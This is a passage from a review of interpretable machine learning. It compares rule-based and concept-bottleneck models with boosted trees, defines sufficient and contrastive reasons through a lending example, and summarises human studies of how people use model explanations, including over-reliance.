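| RRL | 70.0 |
| DR-Net, RL-Net and NeuRules | 65.8 to 66.1 |
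| CORELS | 65.9 |

The earlier rule networks were 9 to 13 points less accurate than boosted trees, but FLARE, whose rules add to the classes' scores, is only about one point less accurate. Most of the earlier networks' gap therefore came from how they combined and trained their rules, rather than from using rules. Those networks were even less accurate than logistic regression and a single decision tree, which are decades old and at least as easy to read. CORELS also did poorly on average, despite its success against COMPAS.

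The accuracy gap varied between datasets. The best version of boosted trees beat FLARE by more than half a point on 25 of the 42 datasets, lost by more than half a point on six, and was within half a point on the other 11. So a user of FLARE would have lost little or no accuracy on 17 datasets, but would have had to train both models to find that out.

FLARE achieves its full score with about 270 rules, which few people would call readable. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also measured smaller versions without tuning:

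| Models averaged | Different rules | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 72.0 |
| 1 | 33 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 67 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 163 | 75.1 |
| 5 | 66 | 75.5 |
| 8 | 107 | 76.3 |
| 8 | 269 | 77.2 |

Cutting the number of rules from 269 to 33 lowers accuracy by 3.2 points, more than switching from boosted trees to FLARE does. For a single model, rules beyond the first 67 add almost no accuracy. Averaging models helps more, and eight averaged models with 107 rules in total are more accurate than one model with 163. Each of the eight is trained on a different part of the data, so their average depends less on which cases happened to be in the sample. Averaging therefore probably reduces what Dziugaite and colleagues call the estimation error.

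Understanding one decision may not require all 270 rules. When FLARE used only the ten largest contributions to each decision, the score fell by about one point on average. The loss was 0.3 points on datasets with two classes and 2.4 on those with more. A lender could therefore base a yes-or-no loan decision on ten contributions with little loss in score, but would still have to keep the whole rule base.

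The gap was wider on TabArena, a benchmark from which Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez took 38 tasks. For the 30 tasks with two classes, TabArena uses ROC AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. For the other eight it uses log-loss, which penalises a model for giving the correct class a low probability. Lower is better. The ranks are averages among 20 methods:

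| Model | ROC AUC | Log-loss | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.850 | 0.267 | 1.6 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.844 | 0.299 | 3.3 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.842 | 0.271 | 3.4 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.841 | 0.279 | 3.7 |
| Random forest | 0.828 | 0.325 | 6.5 |
| FLARE | 0.825 | 0.348 | 6.6 |
| Logistic regression | 0.817 | 0.396 | 7.6 |
| FLARE with about 32 rules | 0.794 | 0.379 | 9.8 |

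CatBoost beat FLARE on all 38 tasks. FLARE's log-loss corresponds to a typical probability of 71 percent for the correct class, compared with 76 or 77 percent for boosted trees. The two benchmarks use different datasets and measures. Macro-F1 evaluates only the final answers, while ROC AUC and log-loss also evaluate the scores behind them. A lender who sets interest rates by risk needs those scores to be good.

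The Explainable Boosting Machine supports Rudin's position better than FLARE does. A person can plot each of its curves and see, for instance, how the score changes with the debt ratio. On the two-class tasks it was slightly ahead of two of the three versions of boosted trees, so this kind of readability lowered accuracy little or not at all. FLARE's rules scored about two points of ROC AUC below the Explainable Boosting Machine on the same tasks. A short rule base isn't always the best simple model. With about 32 rules, FLARE was slightly ahead of logistic regression on the first benchmark but clearly behind it on TabArena's two-class tasks.

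Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez combined both benchmarks and found that FLARE ranked best on datasets with up to 1,000 training cases, with an average rank of 4.8. On larger datasets its rank was between 6.1 and 6.8. Logistic regression fell further, from 5.7 to beyond 8.8. These results are consistent with simple models benefiting most when data are scarce, but small and large datasets may also differ in other ways.

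In a study published in January 2026, Billa and colleagues found a clearer case of the same pattern. They tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets, 137 with a number to predict and 79 with two classes. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, did especially well on small datasets but fell behind as the number of cases grew. More training time did not help. The formulas stayed short however much data there was, so Billa and colleagues think the method's strong preference for short formulas kept it from using the extra information.

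For classification, Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking. The Explainable Boosting Machine had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, was usually worst, but the other methods' results overlapped. Neither the size of a dataset nor the overlap between its classes reliably predicted which method would do best, so a lender has to try several. The study compared readable models only with one another, so its results can help someone choose among them but can't show how much accuracy a black box would add.

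### What concepts cost on images

A model that reads images through concepts can lose accuracy in two places: when it reduces the picture to concept scores, and when it combines those scores into a class. The mechanistic concept bottleneck, which takes its concepts from an existing network's own features, gives an idea of the total. De Santis and colleagues compared it with that network at different limits on how many concepts account for a decision:

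| Task | Original network | About 5 concepts | Average over limits from 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.2% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% |

With about five concepts per decision, accuracy falls by 3 to 7 points. An older method, which took its concepts from a language model, lost 14 points on ImageNet and almost 19 on birds. But part of the remaining accuracy comes from leakage, where the model uses information that its concepts don't describe. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with random words, the model did about as well as with the real ones when each decision used ten or more. Without leakage, a model would probably lose more accuracy than the table shows.

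The sheep-pain model also lost accuracy. Its agreement with the true pain levels was 0.524, compared with 0.609 for a version that Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán trained without the bottleneck. An unrestricted network can use signs of pain that the clinical scale leaves out, but it can also use features of the photographs unrelated to pain, so the higher score may not come entirely from judging pain better.

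The step from concepts to class seems to matter less, provided it adds up evidence. A separate team from the one behind the mechanistic bottleneck, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), tried ordinary neural networks for this step in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*. These rarely did better than weighted sums or short formulas. Letting the model choose among up to five weighted sums helped when the list of concepts was incomplete. A reader can inspect each sum, but not the reason it was chosen for a given picture, because a black-box network makes that choice.

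Rules vary far more at this step. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained several rule learners on the concept scores of the same image network. The tasks had 200 bird species, 717 types of scene and five groups of skin diagnoses, and the scores are macro-F1:

| Second step | Birds | Scenes | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 43.9 | 12.4 | 45.4 |
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 43.6 | 10.9 | 36.5 |
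| LogicCBM | 38.5 | 7.1 | 28.8 |
| RRL | 28.5 | 6.3 | 28.1 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 25.4 | 0.0 | 31.8 |
| NeuRules | 23.0 | 4.2 | 26.2 |

FLARE matches the weighted sum on birds, as expected, because most of its rules have a single condition and add points. Its lead on skin diagnoses deserves little weight because the test had only 395 pictures, and the weighted sum was 4.5 points ahead when both learned from the true concepts instead of the predicted ones. The figures for the Deep Concept Reasoner may be too low, because it normally also uses information taken directly from the image, which it didn't have in this comparison.

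### Why long conjunctions fail

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues found an even larger gap for two methods that classify pictures by joining concepts with AND, one of them the Deep Concept Reasoner. With short lists of concepts, both were accurate and very compact. With more than 100 concepts, they misclassified almost every picture, while models that use weighted sums stayed accurate. The team then trained the models on random subsets of the full list. As the subsets grew, the weighted-sum models became more accurate and the AND models became less accurate, even though a longer list contains more information about the class.

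An AND fails if any one of its conditions fails. Suppose a species has ten characteristic features, and the network detects each of them correctly in 95 percent of photographs. If its mistakes are independent, all ten detections are right with a probability of

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so a rule that requires all ten misses 40 percent of the birds it describes. With 30 conditions it misses 79 percent, and with 112 it misses more than 99 percent. In practice mistakes tend to occur together, for example in a blurred photograph, which makes the figures somewhat less extreme.

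A rule that adds points can tolerate a few mistakes. If each of the ten features is worth one point and a bird needs eight points to qualify, the rule accepts 98.8 percent of the birds of the species it describes. But it also accepts a bird of another species that shares eight of the ten features. Whether this matters depends on how similar the species are.

The training method may have made the failure worse. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues trained the second step on true concept labels, so the rules could not adapt to detection errors. But training on predicted concepts doesn't seem to solve the problem. In the experiments of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, it raised the Deep Concept Reasoner's score on birds only from 23.2 to 25.4, and it lowered LogicCBM's from 40.4 to 38.5.

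Long conjunctions are much safer in tabular data, where a rule with ten conditions such as "debt ratio is at most 0.40" fails only when the application form or the rule itself is wrong.

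## What makes a decision interpretable

A readable model and a readable decision are different things. A decision tree that asks ten questions in a row can contain 1,023 questions in all, far more than anyone can keep in mind, yet each decision depends on only ten answers, which a person can check in a minute. Conversely, the lender's small network with hidden units A and B has nine weights and biases, so anyone can work out its score with a pencil, but the arithmetic doesn't show that two yeses are enough. Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of accuracy covers only the readability of whole models, not of individual predictions.

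### Three senses of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure, for example because they can prove it always arrives at the same solution. Billa and colleagues still used these senses in January 2026, and limited the depth of their decision trees to keep them simulatable.

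Simulatability can refer to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one prediction, and the ten-level tree is simulatable only in the second sense. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable, since a long rule list can be less transparent than a compact network. How long a person can reasonably take to work through a model is subjective. Lipton thinks human limits confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude, but that range is wide enough for one reader to set the limit at three rules and another at three thousand.

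A part of a model can mislead even when its meaning is clear. In Lipton's example, a weighted sum predicts flu, and the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A reader who understands "vaccinated" but takes its weight for the effect of the vaccine could get even the direction of that effect wrong.

Of the three senses of transparency, algorithmic transparency matters least to the person a decision affects. Proof that training always gives the same weights does not explain why a lender refused an applicant's loan. Lipton adds that human decision-makers are not transparent in any of the three senses.

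### Three ways to test it

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable if its workings can be put to people in a way that they understand. They distinguish three kinds of test:

- An application-grounded test gives real users their real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with the model's explanations, and the researcher compares the results with those for explanations written by people.
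- A human-grounded test gives people, often without special training, a simpler task. They might predict the model's output from an explanation, or say what would have to change for a different output.
- A functionally grounded test involves no people. It scores a formal property, such as the depth of a tree.

Counts of rules, conditions and active features are functionally grounded measures. They take little effort, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or the measure. Halving the number of rules makes a model shorter, but whether it also makes the model easier to understand has to be tested separately.

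Doshi-Velez and Kim also argue that some systems, such as machines that sort letters by postal code, need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because long use has shown that the systems work. Explanations become useful when nobody can write down everything the system should achieve. For instance, a lender may want fair decisions without being able to list every form of unfairness in advance.

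### Facts that fix a decision

An applicant who asks why the lender approved a loan wants to know which facts settled it. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about an input that fixes the decision whatever the other facts are, with none to spare. Let x be the applicant, S a set of features and z any other possible applicant. The facts in S fix the decision if

f(x_S ; z_rest) = f(x) for every z

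where the case on the left takes the features in S from x and all the others from z. There are none to spare if the equation fails for some z as soon as one removes any feature from S. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use the term without this last requirement, so for them a complete application form is always a sufficient reason for its own result.

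The hidden unit that computes "at least 2 of 3" approves an applicant with a steady job, low debt and no late payments. Any two of these facts guarantee approval whatever the third is, but no single fact is enough. The approval therefore has three sufficient reasons, one for each pair of facts, and all are equally correct. If an applicant meets exactly two of the conditions, that pair is the only sufficient reason for approval. If the lender refuses an applicant with a steady job, the only sufficient reason is high debt together with a late payment.

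A sufficient reason with no unnecessary facts may still not be the shortest one. Suppose the lender also approves anyone with a guarantor. For an applicant with a guarantor, a steady job, low debt and a late payment, "guarantor" and "steady job and low debt" are both sufficient reasons. One can find a sufficient reason by starting with all the facts and dropping each in turn if the rest still guarantee the decision. The result depends on the order, since dropping the guarantor first leads to the job and the debt, while dropping the job first leads to the guarantor alone.

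### Unneeded facts in a tree

People usually explain a tree's decision by reading out the path that led to it. In the lender's tree, one applicant gets the loan by the path "steady job, high debt, no late payments", which makes it sound as if high debt had helped. The sufficient reason contains only the steady job and the lack of late payments. Four of the tree's six paths include one unneeded fact like this.

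*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives a fast way to find such facts. The method removes a fact from the path and checks whether the remaining facts still rule out every path to a different class. Without "high debt", the applicant above still has a steady job and a clean record. These two facts rule out all three of the tree's refusal paths, because one requires a late payment and the other two apply only to people without a steady job. The debt is therefore unneeded. Without "steady job", the path "no steady job, high debt" becomes possible, so the job has to stay.

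Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found paths with unnecessary tests in trees from textbooks, and even in trees from programs that search for the best small tree. One such tree classifies noughts-and-crosses boards. A path through it tests five squares, although an X in both the top-right and bottom-right corners is enough to determine the answer. Another tree predicts that a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes will reoffend. The two prior offences and an age of at most 25 determine this prediction, so the absence of juvenile crimes doesn't affect it.

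Izza and colleagues prove that for some functions even the smallest tree has paths far longer than the reasons for its decisions. For example, a lender might refuse anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. A tree checks the signs one by one, so the path for an applicant with only the last sign has ten checks, nine of them unnecessary.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if that means giving short explanations. But their algorithms make this less of a problem by removing the unneeded facts from a tree's path in negligible time. A lender can keep the tree and give applicants the shortened reason instead of the full path.

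### What a computer can work out quickly

Barceló and colleagues use questions like these to compare types of model. They call one type more interpretable than another, with respect to a question, if the question is computationally easier to answer for it. Their results for yes-or-no inputs are:

| Question | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Network with hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts fix the decision? | quick | quick | hard |
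| How few facts can fix it? | hard | quick | very hard |
| How few facts must change to reverse it? | quick | quick | hard |
| How many inputs with these facts get a yes? | quick | very hard | very hard |

"Quick" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means nobody knows a method that is quick in every case, and most experts believe none exists. "Very hard" questions would probably still be slow to answer even with a machine that could answer any hard one instantly.

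Short reasons are easy to find in a weighted sum because one can add facts in order of their points, highest first, until they guarantee the decision. Suppose a steady job gives 3 points, low debt 2, a clean record 2 and savings 1, and approval takes 5. For an applicant with all four, the job and low debt reach 5 whatever the other facts are. The job gives the most points and isn't enough alone, so the minimum is two facts. A decision tree has no such order, because the value of one fact depends on which others have already been chosen.

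The network never does better than the other two, which agrees with the common view that networks are harder to interpret. Whether trees or weighted sums do better depends on the question. The bottom row is less bad for weighted sums than it looks, because counting is quick when the points are small whole numbers, as in the scoring systems that lenders and hospitals use.

These results concern the worst case as models grow. The lender's network has only eight possible inputs, so a computer can answer all four questions by trying every one. Barceló and colleagues don't present their measure as the right definition of interpretability. It measures how much computation it takes to answer the questions, and a computer can quickly find the shortest reason for a decision made by a weighted sum of 5,000 features, even though no person could read that sum.

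A common complaint about sufficient reasons is that they grow too long, because they must hold for every possible combination of the other facts. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study a weaker version in which the stated facts only need to fix the decision with a chosen probability, such as 70 percent. But these reasons are harder to find. Take an approved applicant with a steady job, low debt and a late payment, and assume that all combinations of answers are equally common. The lender approves 75 percent of applicants with low debt, but only 50 percent of those with low debt and a late payment. At a 70 percent threshold, low debt is an adequate reason by itself but stops being one when the late payment is added. Dropping facts one at a time can therefore stop before it reaches a smaller adequate reason. Finding a probabilistic reason with no unnecessary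 facts is hard even for decision trees.

The task can be easier for a whole model. Bassan and colleagues look for a set of features that settles the decision with a chosen probability, averaged over all inputs. In the lender's case, job and debt reach 75 percent, meaning that replacing the payment record at random leaves the decision the same three times out of four. Given a fixed dataset, a computer can quickly find such a set with no unnecessary features, even for a neural network, but the same search for a single decision remains hard. The lender could thus learn which features its network mostly relies on and still be unable to work out a short reason for one applicant's decision. The result also describes only the cases in that dataset.

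### What would have had to differ

After a refusal, people often want to know what would have led to approval. A contrastive reason is a set of facts that would reverse the decision if they all changed, with no unnecessary facts included. For the applicant with a steady job, high debt and a late payment, the debt and the late payment are each a contrastive reason, since changing either would lead to approval. The sufficient reason for the refusal is both facts together. For an applicant with three yeses, any two of them form a contrastive reason, because the lender refuses only when at least two change.

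Every sufficient reason shares at least one fact with every contrastive reason. Otherwise, changing the facts in the contrastive reason could reverse the decision without changing the facts that supposedly guarantee it. Izza and colleagues use this link to compute one kind of reason from the other. In a decision tree, each path to another class shows which of the applicant's facts would have to change to reach that class, so there are at most as many contrastive reasons to consider as there are such paths.

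The definition counts facts but does not account for how hard they are to change. "You would have to be ten years older" is a valid contrastive reason, but it gives the applicant nothing to act on. Other changes are too easy: Lipton points out that people can improve the debt ratio in their credit record by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. A contrastive reason based on this ratio is true of the model, but acting on it this way does not make anyone better able to repay.

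### Three conditions and their objections

These notions suggest three conditions for calling a decision interpretable to a particular reader:

1. The reader understands the symbols in the stated reason, and the symbols are grounded.
2. The stated reason fixes the output. If the reason is contrastive, the stated change must reverse the output.
3. The reader can follow the reason from the facts to the decision in the time available.

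The requirement that a person understand the symbols comes from decomposability, and the requirement that they follow the reason applies simulatability to one decision. Neither is much use without the other. For example, the entries on a complete application form always determine the output, but the applicant still has to guess which ones mattered.

Whether a symbol is understood depends on the reader. This is a reason to name the reader, as the conditions do, but not to drop the requirement that symbols be understood. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that experts group information into larger units, so "neurological disorder" may be a single familiar idea to a clinician but need explaining to a patient.

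Some explanations use past cases instead of predicates. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) introduces KernelICL, a method for tables in which every prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of earlier cases. A doctor can look up the patients with the largest weights and understand each record, so the cases meet the condition. The similarity that determines the weights does not, because it is measured in a space of learned numbers and nothing explains why the network placed two patients close together.

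Requiring a reason to guarantee the output can be too strict. A reason for a 20-year-old applicant may need an extra fact only to rule out an impossible case, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The lender could consider only realistic applicants, or accept a reason that holds for 95 percent of applicants with the stated facts. Both options require knowing which combinations of facts are common, and under the second, one in twenty of those applicants gets the opposite decision.

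The same requirement can also be too weak, because a decision may have several sufficient reasons and the lender chooses which to state. An applicant with three yeses who hears only about the job and the payments may not realise that debt matters. A sufficient reason can also be a bad one. If a lender refused everyone whose surname begins with A, the surname would be a sufficient reason for each refusal, and interpretability would expose the rule without justifying it.

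Whether a reader can follow a reason depends on its length and on how much time the reader has. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a quick decision at a patient's bedside with scientific work, where the user may have hours. They also suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model if it confirms what they know. No fixed number of conditions can therefore serve as the limit, and only measuring human performance can show what the limit is for a given task. Length can also be misleading, because replacing a long formula with a name makes a reason shorter only by hiding the formula's length.

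### Hard cases

Nobody could hold a list of 300 rules in mind, but many of the list's decisions may still be interpretable. If the first rule applies, its conditions are the whole reason. If rule 250 refuses an applicant, the reason must include that rule's conditions and enough facts to block every earlier approval rule. Earlier refusal rules don't matter, since they would give the same result. If 120 of the approval rules require low debt, high debt alone blocks all of them. The reason might be four facts long or forty, so whether a decision is interpretable depends on the applicant rather than on the list.

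A very short model can do worse:

```
IF hidden unit 17 is on   THEN refuse
ELSE                      approve
```

The rule determines the output, and anyone can follow it, but readers don't know what it means for unit 17 to be on. Calling the unit "financial stress" helps only if the unit responds to financial stress. With tabular data, one could replace the name with the unit's formula, such as "J + 2D + 2P is above 1" for the lender's unit A. Every symbol would then have a meaning, but the formula for a unit with hundreds of inputs would be too long to follow.

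FLARE in its standard form can have up to 960 weighted rules, about 270 of them different. Its symbols are mostly clear because they are labels on table features, but the sum of the rules is harder to interpret. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez explain a decision by listing the rules that contributed most. For the 27-year-old woman whose income the model placed below $50,000, those rules concern her age, education, marital status and similar facts. Her total was 2.85, and a very high capital gain would have subtracted 3.94. Unless other rules on capital gain offset this, the change would have reversed the decision, so every sufficient reason for the decision must include her capital gain. It is missing from the main contributions because a rule whose conditions are not met adds nothing to the total, so the list shows how the total arose but can omit facts that determined the outcome.

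The small version of FLARE has about 33 rules with an average of 1.4 conditions each, or roughly 46 conditions in total. A patient reader could check the whole sum, including the rules that did not apply. This makes it a much better candidate for interpretable decisions, though 46 conditions may already be too many.

XNNTAB predicts from a network's hidden features and describes them with rules, but its explanations can be long and its rules incomplete. Elhadri and colleagues call each rule simple because it has only two or three conditions, yet a decision draws on about 29 active features for the Adult census data and 115 for Covertype, a forest dataset. At about 2.2 conditions per rule, explaining a decision takes roughly 63 conditions for one person's income and 250 for one patch of forest. The spam model is much easier to follow, with about three active features and ten conditions per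 decision. However, its rules describe the features less reliably, covering only 31 to 56 percent of the cases that strongly activate them.

An average decision about a car uses 27 features, which take about 59 conditions to describe, although the table has only seven columns. A sufficient reason in terms of the original columns can therefore never contain more than seven facts. It would tell a buyer which facts settled the decision, though not how the network reached it. There are only 1,728 possible cars, so a computer can find the shortest such reason by trying every combination. Covertype has 54 columns, which is far too many for this method, and finding the shortest reason for a network's decision is computationally very hard.

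## What people can do with rules and concepts

Experiments on how people use rules and concepts measure four outcomes. For example, a loan officer using the lender's rules may be able to predict what they will recommend, make better decisions with them than without, notice when a recommendation is wrong, and trust them. Any of these can occur without the others. An officer who accepts every recommendation without reading it makes good decisions if the rules are good, but catches none of their mistakes. Researchers call following wrong advice over-reliance.

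### Predicting the model

Most experiments on the size and form of rules test whether people can work out what the rules imply. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote rule sets by hand about the meals and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation from the rules, check a given recommendation against them, or decide whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and never spent more than five minutes on one question. They estimated how many seconds each kind of complexity added to a correct answer:

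| Change to the rule set | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each "then" part | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Defining the concepts separately by name | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The effect in the last row is too small to distinguish from no effect. An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that several rules share. For example, a lender might define "reliable payer" as "steady job AND no late payments" and use the name in other rules. This shortens the rules, but participants were faster when each rule spelled out the combination. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions make a rule set harder to scan. Participants needed all the concepts for every question, and all of them were new, so a name that a doctor already knows may slow the doctor less.

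Complexity had no clear effect on accuracy, probably because the instructions told people to put accuracy before speed. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed fact than to make predictions, and they got those questions wrong more often. A lender who wants applicants to know what would reverse a refusal should therefore tell them, instead of leaving them to work it out from the rules. The rule sets had at most ten lines besides the definitions, so the seconds per line may not apply to a list of 300 rules.

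The layout of a model also affects how well people can use it. Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared decision tables with trees and rules on credit-scoring problems. A decision table gives the lender's policy like this:

| Steady job | Low debt | No late payments | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | either | approve |
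| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | either | refuse |

These are the six paths of the lender's tree, with every fact in a fixed column. People answered more accurately, faster and more confidently with tables than with the other formats, and found tables the easiest to use.

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, found that people could describe classes faster and more accurately from unordered rules than from a rule list, where each rule depends on those above it. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 70 students, whose predictions were most accurate with two kinds of rule set and least accurate with a rule list. But each student made only two predictions, and the models differed in size as well as form.

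People who can predict a model's outputs may still be unable to state its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 51 people saw fully correct explanations of a model that classified unfamiliar time series. Of the 23 who then predicted at least 80 percent of its outputs, 12 described the rule correctly, 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Among people who saw explanations that were only 85 percent correct, 17 described the rule correctly, but 9 of those 17 predicted fewer than 80 percent of the outputs. Some of this mismatch may arise because such a rule is hard to put into words.

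### Clear models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether understanding a model helps people notice when it is wrong, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the prediction. The predictions were almost always identical across these versions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

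In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best. But they followed its estimates no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to follow the model, because it was more accurate, on average, than the people who adjusted its estimates.

To test whether people would correct the model's mistakes, the study used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. People who saw the model's weights corrected this estimate less than people who didn't. The second experiment, with prices lowered to typical US levels, gave the same result. People who saw all eight weights were also the worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments.

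In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimate of every price before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then measured the weight of advice, which is how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who raises their estimate from $1.0 million to $1.1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.4 million gives the advice a weight of 0.25. On average, people gave about the same weight to predictions from the clear two-feature model and the black box with eight features. This time, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting the price of the overpriced apartment.

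One explanation is that a display full of numbers distracts people from the odd facts of a case, unless they have already studied the case themselves. The fourth experiment supported this. Seeing the weights again put people at a disadvantage, but a message that the mix of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual removed that disadvantage and improved their estimates. A lender could flag unusual applications, or ask officers to record their own view before they see the model's.

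These experiments tested members of the public on a single task, with a weighted sum instead of rules. Visible weights can still help people find mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the overpriced apartment by reading the weights and noticing that the model valued extra bathrooms too highly. They were deliberately searching for flaws, which is a different task from pricing one apartment after another.

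### Deciding with concepts

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, September 2026) reports two experiments with 705 people. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person classified ten items and never learned whether an answer was correct. The model classified eight of the ten correctly.

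Participants had one of four levels of support. Some had no help, and some saw only the model's answer. Others also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a bird. The last group could also switch concepts on or off and see whether the model's answer changed. The share of correct classifications was:

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
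|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, people did clearly better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, but the three kinds did not differ reliably. On sparrows, only the two kinds that included concepts were clearly better than no support, and neither was clearly better than the model's answer alone. The model's answers were 80 percent correct, and even the best groups were only about three points more accurate.

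Concepts helped people catch the model's mistakes on emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the model's answer. On sparrows, by contrast, the averages imply that unaided people correctly classified about 70 percent of the birds that the model got wrong. Accuracy on those birds was lower with help, at about 55 percent with the model's answer, about 50 percent with fixed concepts and 60 percent with changeable ones. These differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest that people relied too much on the model. The overall gain on sparrows came from birds that the model classified correctly, where accuracy rose from 74 percent without help to 90 percent with fixed concepts.

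Bogani and colleagues excluded 38 percent of the participants in the sparrow experiment, mostly for failing attention checks, and two thirds of those failures were in the unaided group. To keep the groups equal in size, they stopped assigning people at random after the first 400. The results were the same for those 400 alone. The unaided people who remained may have been unusually attentive. If so, the experiment understates how much the model helped.

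### Who corrects the concepts

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did, 31 of 87 on emails and 30 of 86 on sparrows. The changes people made were mostly sensible. On sparrows, they changed 33 percent of the wrongly detected concepts and 5 percent of the correct ones. On emails, the figures were 22 and 9 percent. People classified 88 percent of sparrows correctly when they changed at least one concept and 79 percent when they changed none. On emails, the two figures were nearly the same, at 82 and 83 percent.

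When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never changed a concept, this group's accuracy on sparrows rose from 83 to 86 percent. People who saw only the model's answer scored 79 percent, and the difference is only just significant (p = 0.049). But leaving people out means the comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups. People who check concepts may be more careful in general, and might have done better with any kind of support.

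Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection problem but argue that it probably can't explain the whole result, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement on emails. Their own regressions weaken this argument. The exclusion raised the odds of a correct answer from 1.98 to 2.69 times those of the unaided group on sparrows, and from 1.65 to 2.04 times on emails. The email gain is smaller, but it occurred even though changing concepts did not improve accuracy there, so careful people may account for part of the sparrow result as well. An experiment could settle this by requiring a random half of the participants to review every concept.

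Bogani and colleagues think concepts help most when people find the task difficult and the concepts are easy to identify. Two of them labelled the concepts independently and agreed 90 percent of the time on sparrows, but only 74 percent on emails. Concepts may also have helped less with emails because correcting the model's detections barely improved its accuracy. The email model was right 92.3 percent of the time with its own detections and 93 percent with the dataset's concept labels. Using the dataset's labels raised the sparrow model's accuracy from 81.4 to 100 percent, because the two species differ on all six labels. The sparrow photographs were also unusually suitable, since Bogani and colleagues kept only those in which every relevant body part was visible.

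People don't always change a concept to correct it. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied dermatology experts classifying images and lay people playing blackjack. Only about half of the experts' changes corrected errors. When the blackjack model was accurate, players made nearly three quarters of their changes for other reasons, apparently to see how the model would respond. Such probing can teach people how a model works, but Furby and colleagues warn that it may be impractical for many users. In both studies, people made changes less often over time. The blackjack study had only 13 people per group.

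### Trust and reliance

People's stated trust in a system does not reliably predict their behaviour. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people were more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed both equally closely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between people's trust ratings and how often they followed an AI system's advice, so trust accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in following it. People who made more use of the evidence behind the advice tended to trust the system less.

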